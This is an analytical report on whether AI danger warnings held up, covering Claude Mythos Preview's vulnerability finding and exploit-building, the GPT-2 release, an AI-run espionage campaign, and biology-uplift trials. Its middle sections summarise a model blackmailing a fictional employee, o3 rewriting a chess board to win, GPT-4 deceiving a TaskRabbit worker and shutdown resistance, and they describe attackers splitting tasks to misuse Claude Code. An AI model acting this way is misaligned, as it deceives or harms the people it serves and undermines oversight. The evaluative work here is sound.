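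Stenberg concluded that the hype was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools, including AISLE's, had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and had probably found a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. He added that those tools had easier bugs to find because they went first.

A single scan by Mythos Preview clearly did not find every vulnerability in curl. AISLE's system found six more after the maintainers had dealt with the Mythos report. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, then announced an October release that would fix 22, one of them "rather significant". Some of these may have been in newer code.

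In November Anthropic scanned curl again through a new service, apparently without saying which model it used, and reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs, and the change recommended in one report would have created the flaw it warned about. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability, which partly explains why they accepted so few.

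Partner organisations had much stronger results. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

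Heavy spending could explain much of that rise. Anyone who pays for more search attempts will find more flaws, even with an older model. Carlini and colleagues searched OpenBSD a thousand times for under $20,000. At that rate, the $100 million in free use would pay for at least 5,000 batches of a thousand searches. An increase of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws, and organisations that had barely used AI for this work before could plausibly have multiplied their effort by more than that. Epoch AI also points out that the partners are not neutral witnesses, because they received free credits. Epoch AI has an interest too, because it may receive a large grant from Coefficient Giving.

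To separate the effect of the model from the effect of spending, someone would have to give an old and a new model the same budget on the same code. The closest test is one Anthropic ran itself, in which each model made one attempt from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 basic crashes, and Mythos Preview caused 595 of the same kinds, a little over twice as many. But Fort notes that Mythos Preview costs several times as much to use, so its advantage could be small on an equal budget.

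Anthropic's totals also depended on the model's own severity ratings. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects had produced 23,019 findings, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later used Anthropic's public ledger of reports to compare the model's ratings with the maintainers'. The model's ratings held up less well as larger samples and outside judges became available.

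| Date in 2026 | Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Contractors hired by Anthropic | 198 reports | Agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% |
| May | Mostly six outside security firms | 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical | 90.6% were real, and 62.4% were high or critical |
| About September | Maintainers of the software | Findings in the ledger with both ratings | The model rated 91.5% high or critical, the maintainers 51.3% |

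Garrity also doubts that nine in ten findings are real, because the ledger showed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). That comparison proves little, since Anthropic can withdraw a report much faster than a volunteer can repair a flaw, and 2,096 others were still pending. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on which flaws matter most and benefits when customers distrust raw counts.

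The claim to have found thousands of serious flaws still holds after these corrections. Even if only half of the 6,202 findings deserved their rating, that would leave more than 3,000 in open-source software alone. The evidence does not show that Mythos Preview was much better than other models at finding them. Epoch AI reached the same view in June. It also said the model judged severity better than its predecessors, but the maintainers' ratings have since made that harder to believe.

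### Building attacks

Anthropic's most striking result for Mythos Preview came from its own Firefox test, in which the model turned flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits 181 times. Opus 4.6 had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. The test used a mock-up of one part of the browser, without several of its usual defences. Mythos Preview's success rate collapsed once the testers removed two particular bugs, so most of the 181 exploits probably relied on those two.

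Academics soon produced harder tests. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench, which uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. The model receives a flawed version of V8 along with the repair, and must build an exploit while V8's internal defences are on. A program scores the result. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview ran code of its choice by exploiting 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model on the scoreboard did this, with two flaws and the help of specially built software.

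ExploitGym, a larger test led by university researchers, tests models on 898 known flaws, with a two-hour limit for each and some defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Mythos Preview's score looks low partly because many of the flaws cannot be used to run code. The test's designers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% can be used that way.

Anthropic ran its own models in both tests. The designers of ExploitBench checked its results and transcripts, which makes a serious exaggeration unlikely there. Fort's opinion is also useful, because he has a commercial reason to play down the model. He wrote that creative exploit-building was where "Mythos-class capability genuinely separates". The FreeBSD flaw left room for only about 304 bytes of attack code. Mythos Preview's attack needed more than 1,000, so the model split it across 15 requests. None of Fort's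 small models proposed this. Several suggested other ways around the limit, but he did not test whether they would work.

The claim about building attacks is therefore the best supported of the four, but even Anthropic reports limits. For example, the model found a flaw in software that keeps a cloud service's customers apart from one another, but could not produce a working exploit for it. Both academic tests also give the model a known flaw, so neither measures whether it can find a flaw and then build an attack that uses it.

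### The lead over other models

Anthropic mostly compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, so its comparisons did not show how far the model was ahead of OpenAI's or Google's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared several companies' models on the same tasks.

Some of AISI's tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with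 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

In May AISI retested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, matching the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI explains that several early tests used an internal version weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, so people who saw little difference from GPT-5.5 were often right about the version they had seen.

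Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones, a split at least as favourable to Mythos Preview as 6 to 3 would still happen about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of a gap. AISI's shorter tasks can't distinguish the models, because both completed nearly all of even the longest ones.

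AISI relies on companies for access to models that aren't generally available, and it might lose that access if it published a harsh report. AISI also matters more to the British government if models are dangerous. Still, it published GPT-5.5's result, which weakened Anthropic's claim to be unmatched, and it described its tests' shortcomings in detail.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of them about building exploits, into a single index and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The two intervals overlap, so the gap between the models could be anywhere from negligible to most of a year. Four tests contributed a lot to the estimate for Mythos Preview: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulations and an Anthropic test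 of stealing from blockchain contracts. Anthropic ran its own models in all of these except AISI's, so Epoch AI's estimate is not fully independent of Anthropic.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier, who reportedly advises AISLE, called the belief that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models "just not true". The evidence is too limited for that much confidence in either direction. In building attacks, Mythos Preview was probably ahead of every other model that outsiders had tested by spring 2026, but by months rather than years. Anthropic did not claim a lasting lead either. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of this strength to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

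### Danger to the world's software

AISI's simulated networks had no one defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws AI has found. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence of real attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, about the same as the 1.4% it calculated for vulnerabilities in general. Joos's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (2026) adds that Glasswing's first roughly 23,000 findings had led to 126 officially published vulnerabilities and one confirmed attack.

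These figures barely test Anthropic's warning, though they are often cited against it. The people who found the flaws mostly reported them so they could be fixed, and few attackers, if any, had access to Mythos Preview. We would expect few attacks if the warning was exaggerated, but also if it was right and restricting access worked. Meanwhile, Joos reports that the first confirmed attack now comes within 80 days of disclosure for half of all exploited flaws, down from 120 a year earlier, though nobody has traced this change to one model. Recorded Future (2026), a threat-intelligence company, found that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of the year added to existing methods and did not run on their own.

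Slow repairs give the warning some support. By late May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported, and some had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Garrity found that, about five months after the launch, fewer than one in ten of Anthropic's 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer. If another company's model can find the same flaws, attackers may find them before anyone repairs them. The backlog also weakens Anthropic's promise of later disclosure, because the 135-day limit starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw, and it covers only the flaws Anthropic had fingerprinted.

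Anthropic's published records made outside checking harder too. Garrity noticed that its dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws while the ledger showed 202, and that its separate lists of official vulnerability numbers did not match. Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the data. Careless bookkeeping could explain the mismatches, but a company that asks the public to trust its totals should be able to make them agree.

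Epoch AI noted in June that GPT-5.5 had gone on sale without causing a catastrophe, although it was weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits. That month Anthropic released a modestly stronger successor, Claude Mythos 5, shortly before the US government forced the company to withdraw its most advanced models for a few weeks. In October Anthropic opened its strongest cyber models, with fewer safeguards, to security professionals who pass its checks. Attackers have therefore never had free use of Mythos Preview, and the claim that it would endanger the world's software remains untested. AISI says it is adding active defenders to its simulations, and the results would be better evidence on the claim than another count of flaws.

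## Other AI warnings compared with what happened next

Four other AI warnings have been tested more than Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview. For each one, the table shows the outcome and who overstated the evidence.

| Warning | Outcome by late 2026 | Who overstated it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2 for fear of misuse (2019) | Overtaken by later models | The press |
| Anthropic reports a largely AI-run spying campaign (2025) | Still unverifiable in its details | Anthropic's own announcement, and the press |
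| Models blackmail people in laboratory scenarios (2025) | True but misreported | The press; critics also blame researchers' wording |
| Anthropic publishes an attack on the HAWK signature scheme (2026) | Confirmed | The press |

### GPT-2 and the words "too dangerous"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn a short opening into several coherent paragraphs. The company published a technical paper, samples and a small version, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full size, but withheld the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI called its decision "an experiment" and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It also reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires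 burning under water and produced reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar topics such as Brexit.

The next day's headlines were more definite. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) reported that OpenAI considered GPT-2 "too dangerous to make public", although the word "dangerous" does not appear in OpenAI's post. Many academics thought that even OpenAI's milder wording was exaggerated. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction from language researchers, who said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to get media attention.

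OpenAI then released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November. By August, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, it had found no malicious uses of the versions already public, and it knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. When a team at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's writing, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version half its size, public since August, scored 6.72. Holding back the full model for the last few months therefore probably prevented very little misuse.

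OpenAI published its finding about misuse on the day it released the full GPT-2 model, so it can't cover what people did with that model afterwards. Stronger models soon made that question less important. The abuses OpenAI listed have occurred with later systems, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes fraud and influence operations by people using Claude. OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse to expect, but GPT-2 was probably too unreliable to cause much of it.

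### A spying campaign with no public traces

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into "a handful" of them. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing defences, and they split each attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as using stolen passwords.

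Anthropic had mixed interests in reporting this incident. It had to admit that spies had misused its product, but it also argued that the abilities they used made Claude "crucial for cyber defense", which is a reason to buy Claude.

The report describes the attack phase by phase but names no victims and gives no indicators of compromise, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other organisations could check their own systems for. Kevin Beaumont, who had just criticised the MIT ransomware paper, complained in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that defenders could do nothing with it. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often people had intervened and where the model had failed. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the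 report "marketing guff" in a post that the AI Incident Database quotes.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. The analyst Jeremy Kirk told Information Age that he would like to hear from one of the 30 targets. A victim could have confirmed the break-in, but only Anthropic's logs could show how much of the work Claude had done.

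The 80 to 90% figure also leaves out the work of building the software framework that directed Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that people had to do this, and that it took the most human effort. He thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. That is a large saving in labour, but the attackers still needed skilled people.

Anthropic's short public announcement, which has the same title as the full report, made the campaign sound more impressive than the report did. Anthropic first wrote in the announcement that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The announcement credits the AI with 80 to 90% of "the campaign", while the report credits it with that share of the tactical work. According to the report, Claude "frequently overstated findings", but according to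 the announcement it made errors only "occasionally". CyberScoop's article opens with a further exaggeration, that Anthropic had described a group breaching at least 30 organisations, when Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and a few successes.

American officials repeated the story without confirming it. Two weeks after the announcement, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) summarised the campaign in a letter asking Anthropic to testify, citing Anthropic's report as its source. In March 2026, the US director of national intelligence told senators about AI-assisted hacking, but her example was an extortion operation from the previous August (Defense One, 2026). The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, quoted by TechInformed, concluded that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited" because AI systems could not reliably carry out long attacks without people. This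 conclusion fits Anthropic's detailed account, which included human checkpoints, better than the headline version.

There is better evidence that other groups now work in a similar way. In *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Joyce (2026) says that the Google threat intelligence group she heads had seen a suspected Chinese group use AI agents to map the networks of Asian technology firms and switch between hacking tools. Google sells security products, so it may gain from the alarm, but it has no obvious reason to support a competitor's story. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the 2025 method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This time it published indicators of compromise for a Russian campaign, and noted that Microsoft had already described the same way of attacking hotel guests over Wi-Fi. It also called the 2025 campaign only "suspected state-sponsored", though it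 had been highly confident in the original announcement. Outsiders still cannot check who the 2025 victims were, who attacked them or how much of the work Claude did.

### Blackmail in a made-up office

Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study was set entirely in a fictional company. The researchers had a model play the company's AI assistant and gave it an objective. The model read company emails showing that an employee who might block the objective was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair after the researchers had closed off other ways of reaching the objective and put it under strong pressure.

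*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, criticises the blackmail study and others like it. The researchers accept that the study shows a model can produce harmful behaviour, but argue that it tells us little about how often a model would do so in a less contrived situation. They compare such studies to research in the 1970s, when scientists believed they had taught apes to use sign language. Herbert Terrace reviewed hours of video of his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting its signs. The writers of an AI scenario could prompt blackmail in much the same way. The researchers also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one.

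They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. For example, a researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. Nobody would be frightened if the model wavered. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying a shutdown order may be doing the same thing, but researchers have described that behavior as resistance to human control.

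Summerfield and colleagues blame some of the exaggeration on journalists and some on researchers. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, the model reportedly tricked a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing. In a study of models that cheat at chess, the researchers stretched the definition of hacking to include moves that were merely unexpected. Their main result for OpenAI's o3 still holds, because the model tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games.

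The paper also points out that most of these studies came from a small, close-knit group that already believed very powerful AI could arrive soon. As with the psychotherapists, this researcher allegiance is a reason to check their results rather than reject them. The critics' scepticism is more credible because they work at an institute that tests models for danger, which had little to gain by casting doubt on the evidence.

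One of the researchers behind the blackmail study welcomed the paper and agreed that estimating how likely a model is to misbehave requires control conditions. The blackmail study, however, was a form of red-teaming, and one counterexample, even a contrived one, is enough to disprove the claim that a model always follows its rules. The researcher objected to the suggestion that the team had "admitted" the artificial set-up in its supplementary material, saying the team had put the set-up at the front of all its discussion of the work. In this researcher's view, the actor comparison supports describing models as having goals, because users mostly meet one character, the default assistant, and that character's goals matter even if the model could play many others.

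This reply justifies using the study to show that blackmail is possible, but not citing it as evidence that an ordinary office assistant is likely to blackmail its users. To estimate that likelihood, researchers would have to give the model honest ways to reach its objective, reduce the pressure and count how often it still made threats. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an AI agent's unsanctioned behaviour in its own tests as "possible, sustained, and new", but it could not be sure how far the agent had believed the situation was fictional.

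### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review, and was a candidate to become a US standard. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that roughly halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

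The HAWK signature scheme hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The designers disguise an orderly lattice, and an attacker has to undo the disguise. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could halve HAWK's security, measured in bits. Straznickas and Weis (2026), who work at Anthropic, showed how to find such a symmetry. For a small version called HAWK-256, the estimated number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a reduction of about 67 million times. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. HAWK also came with a proof that forging signatures would require solving the underlying puzzle. *Summary of the HAWK attack* explains that the proof still holds, but the puzzle is easier than the designers had estimated.

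Anthropic published code that runs the attack so that others could try it. It had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the day after publication. Their withdrawal is a statement against interest, because they gave up years of work on a possible standard. Qtonic Quantum (2026) warned that the roughly 17 hours between the public post and the withdrawal were not the time it took to evaluate the attack.

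The second result in the same announcement is much harder to check. Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. Nobody can run the attack because it needs 2^105 chosen messages, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. The designers' confirmation of the HAWK attack doesn't help in judging this one. Anthropic said that neither result threatened any system in use.

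Some news reports were less careful. Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) called HAWK "broken". Léo Ducas, one of its designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that it was not completely broken. It would still be safe with larger keys, but too inefficient to compete.

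The attack is weaker evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Claude could do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. Daniël van Gent thought that his work with Pulles had been missing only one modest step. Both men have an interest in defending their own contributions, but their 2025 proof was public before Claude began. Claude did find the missing step, directed by someone who was not an expert in lattices. But people had chosen the direction of the research, and Ducas considers that choice the harder part.

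### Famous warnings and heeded warnings

One of these four warnings was confirmed, but four cases are too few to estimate what share of AI warnings are true. Even if someone had drawn them at random, the share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. Nobody did, and people remember warnings that were dramatic or later embarrassed someone, and forget the cautious ones that turned out to be roughly right.

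Companies also select which cases to publish. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. Its June study of 832 banned accounts gives a broader picture, although it included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. In a fairer test, researchers would examine every warning that a set of companies published in one year, and would decide what counts as confirmation before anyone looked at the outcomes.

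A true warning can also look false because people acted on it. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose that half of all warnings are true, that an ignored true warning leads to harm 80% of the time, and that precautions reduce this to 10%. False warnings never lead to harm. If no harm follows a warning, the probability that it was true falls from 50% to 17% if people ignored it, but only to 47% if they took precautions. The absence of harm after people heed a warning is therefore weak evidence that the warning was false.

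Anyone whose warning was false can say that the precautions worked. That claim is more believable if they said beforehand what would change their mind. OpenAI partly did this with GPT-2 in August 2019, when it wrote that malicious use of the half-size model could change its plan to release the full one. Staged release also let the company watch what people did with a weaker model while it held back the stronger one, so the lack of known misuse was some evidence against the warning. Anthropic's response to the spying campaign allowed no such comparison, because it banned the attackers' accounts and nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise.

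People can sometimes test a danger without waiting for harm. HAWK never went into use, so its flaw will probably never harm anyone, and counting attacks would make the warning look like a false alarm. But anyone who doubts the flaw can check it by running the code.

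## Controlled trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology

In the summer of 2025, a controlled trial tested whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology. Novices who could use AI were no more likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks than novices who had only the internet. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), the newest evidence on this question, re-examined the trial and reported that the large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) had often given the novices wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes. The 2025 result may therefore understate what current models can do, but it remains important because the trial was unusually careful, was partly funded by AI companies, and did not find the danger many experts expected.

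### Why a trial is harder to slant than a benchmark

A company that wants its model to look dangerous can choose the benchmark questions that the model answers best. Even if the company chooses fairly, a score of, say, 60% on a set of virology questions doesn't show how many a person with a search engine would have answered correctly, or whether someone who had the answers could put them into practice.

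In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI system, so the two groups should be alike in other ways. The group without AI shows how far novices can get with ordinary resources. The researchers register their main outcome before they begin, so they can't measure several outcomes and then present the most alarming one as the purpose of the study. The people who score the results don't know who had AI, so they can't score one group more leniently.

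None of this controls the choice of question, and drug companies used that choice to get the answers they wanted even from properly blinded trials. Researchers could cause alarm by picking a task that consists mostly of looking things up, or reassure people by picking one so hard that almost everybody fails. The task in the 2025 trial was too hard, apparently by accident.

### The Active Site trial

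*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for which Active Site, a non-profit that measures how much AI helps people with biology, recruited 153 people in the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Of these participants, 77 could use the internet and the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

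Nobody taught either group how to do the five tasks, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody could make anything dangerous.

An independent statistician assigned people to the groups using random numbers from a public US government source. Two couriers who had no part in the design or analysis collected the samples, and staff shuffled the two groups' samples together before testing them. The researchers wrote their analysis code before they learned who was in which group. They could not hide from the participants whether they had AI.

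The main outcome was completing all three "core" tasks, which four of the 77 AI users and five of the 76 others did. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. The rates for single tasks come from Active Site's own summary.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
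| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

AI users did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. Cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, AI users were ahead on 21 of them. This is closer to a lead on four tasks than to 21 separate successes, because the steps follow one another, and a group that gets more people past the first step will tend to stay ahead on later ones.

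Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of AI users succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the others (P = 0.025). This could have made an alarming headline, but the researchers had not corrected for testing several tasks, so it could easily be luck. They reported it after the null result on the main outcome. Their wording does slightly overstate the evidence for AI's effect in places. For example, they write in their discussion that AI "did improve" cell culture, which is a firmer claim than the success rates for the full group can support.

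### Who paid, and what the null result is worth

Three organizations funded the trial: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up; Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues say they consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on a ten-member advisory board that assessed the ethical risks of publishing and then authorized publication. Staff from six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also helped with design and operations.

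The trial's null result was published even though its funders had seats on the board that approved publication. This does not fit the simplest version of the threat inflation charge, which is that funding from AI companies and biosecurity donors produces alarming findings and keeps dull ones unpublished.

The result was especially awkward for Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4 was one of the models that Active Site's novices used. The company had placed the model under stricter safeguards in May 2025, partly because of its own small trials with novices, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

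But AI companies also benefit from evidence that their models are safe to sell, so the null result was only partly against their interests. It was less welcome for Active Site, which wants to repeat the trial and might have raised money more easily if it had found a danger. Hiding the result would also have been difficult, because the researchers had registered the trial and a second organisation was collecting forecasts of the outcome. Its publication is good evidence that these funders don't insist on alarming results, but little evidence about subtler influence, such as which experiments they choose to pay for.

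### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so luck had a large effect on the comparison. If two more AI users had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate, 7.8% against 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

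The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Suppose someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to have no effect. The result would be non-significant 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if it had no effect. On learning only that the result was not significant, this person should lower their belief in a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling lowers the belief from 50% to 22%.

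The trial is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. If 27% of AI users could complete the core tasks under these conditions, four or fewer out of 77 would do so in about one in a million trials.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is a reasonable idea to test in the next trial rather than a finding of this one. A commentator who cites the trial as proof that AI doesn't help novices overstates the result, and so does one who cites only the 21 steps.

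### What the forecasters expected

The 27% figure was a real forecast. While the trial was running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its results: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median predictions for completing all three core tasks.

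| Forecasters | Internet only | AI and internet | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. With only 17 virologists, the gaps between groups are uncertain.

The experts overestimated how often novices would succeed, both with AI and without it. Critics could take the high forecasts as evidence that people who work on biological danger exaggerate it. But someone who wanted AI to look dangerous would have no reason to overestimate the group without AI, since a high success rate there leaves less for AI to add. The virologists were furthest off, yet they expected the smallest relative gain from AI. They seem mainly to have underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner.

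This explains only part of the error. If the forecasters had misjudged only the difficulty of the tasks, their estimates should have been too high by a similar factor for both groups. Their median was 1.8 times too high for the internet group and about five times too high for the AI group, so they also overestimated how much AI would help. Motive is still not the most likely reason. The superforecasters, whose reputations depend on accuracy, also expected AI to double the success rate. By then OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, and it was natural to assume that some of this ability would carry over to lab work. Hong and colleagues add that forecasters also tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments, where nobody is accused of inflating a threat.

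After the results, the forecasters also lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The outbreak had to kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage, and laboratory accidents counted. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The forecasters expected 7% of AI users to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030.

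### Trials on paper

Tests done on a computer, without lab work, have produced more alarming results. Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems. Those with only the internet got about 5% right, and those with AI got about 17%. The researchers had experts' scores for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

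The effect is too large to dismiss, but the researchers overstate it. They write that AI made novices "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy increased by a factor of about 3.4. Ten participants switched between working with and without AI in a fixed order rather than a random one. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had what the researchers call "ample" time.

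Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what the researchers measured in any AI safety test and which claims that supports. One figure in the summary of the computer study fails this check. Zhang and colleagues write there that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. In the body of the paper, these participants gave no indication of difficulty, which is not the same as reporting little difficulty.

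Scale Labs went further in its announcement, writing that AI can in some cases approximate "years of study in biology" in hours. The novices had answered questions that trained people find hard, which is a much narrower achievement. Scale AI sells services to AI developers, so a finding that models need careful testing is in its commercial interest.

AI made no clear difference on one set of problems, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without it. The researchers had given every novice the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed most of the searching that AI might have helped with. They had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so this result is weak evidence either way.

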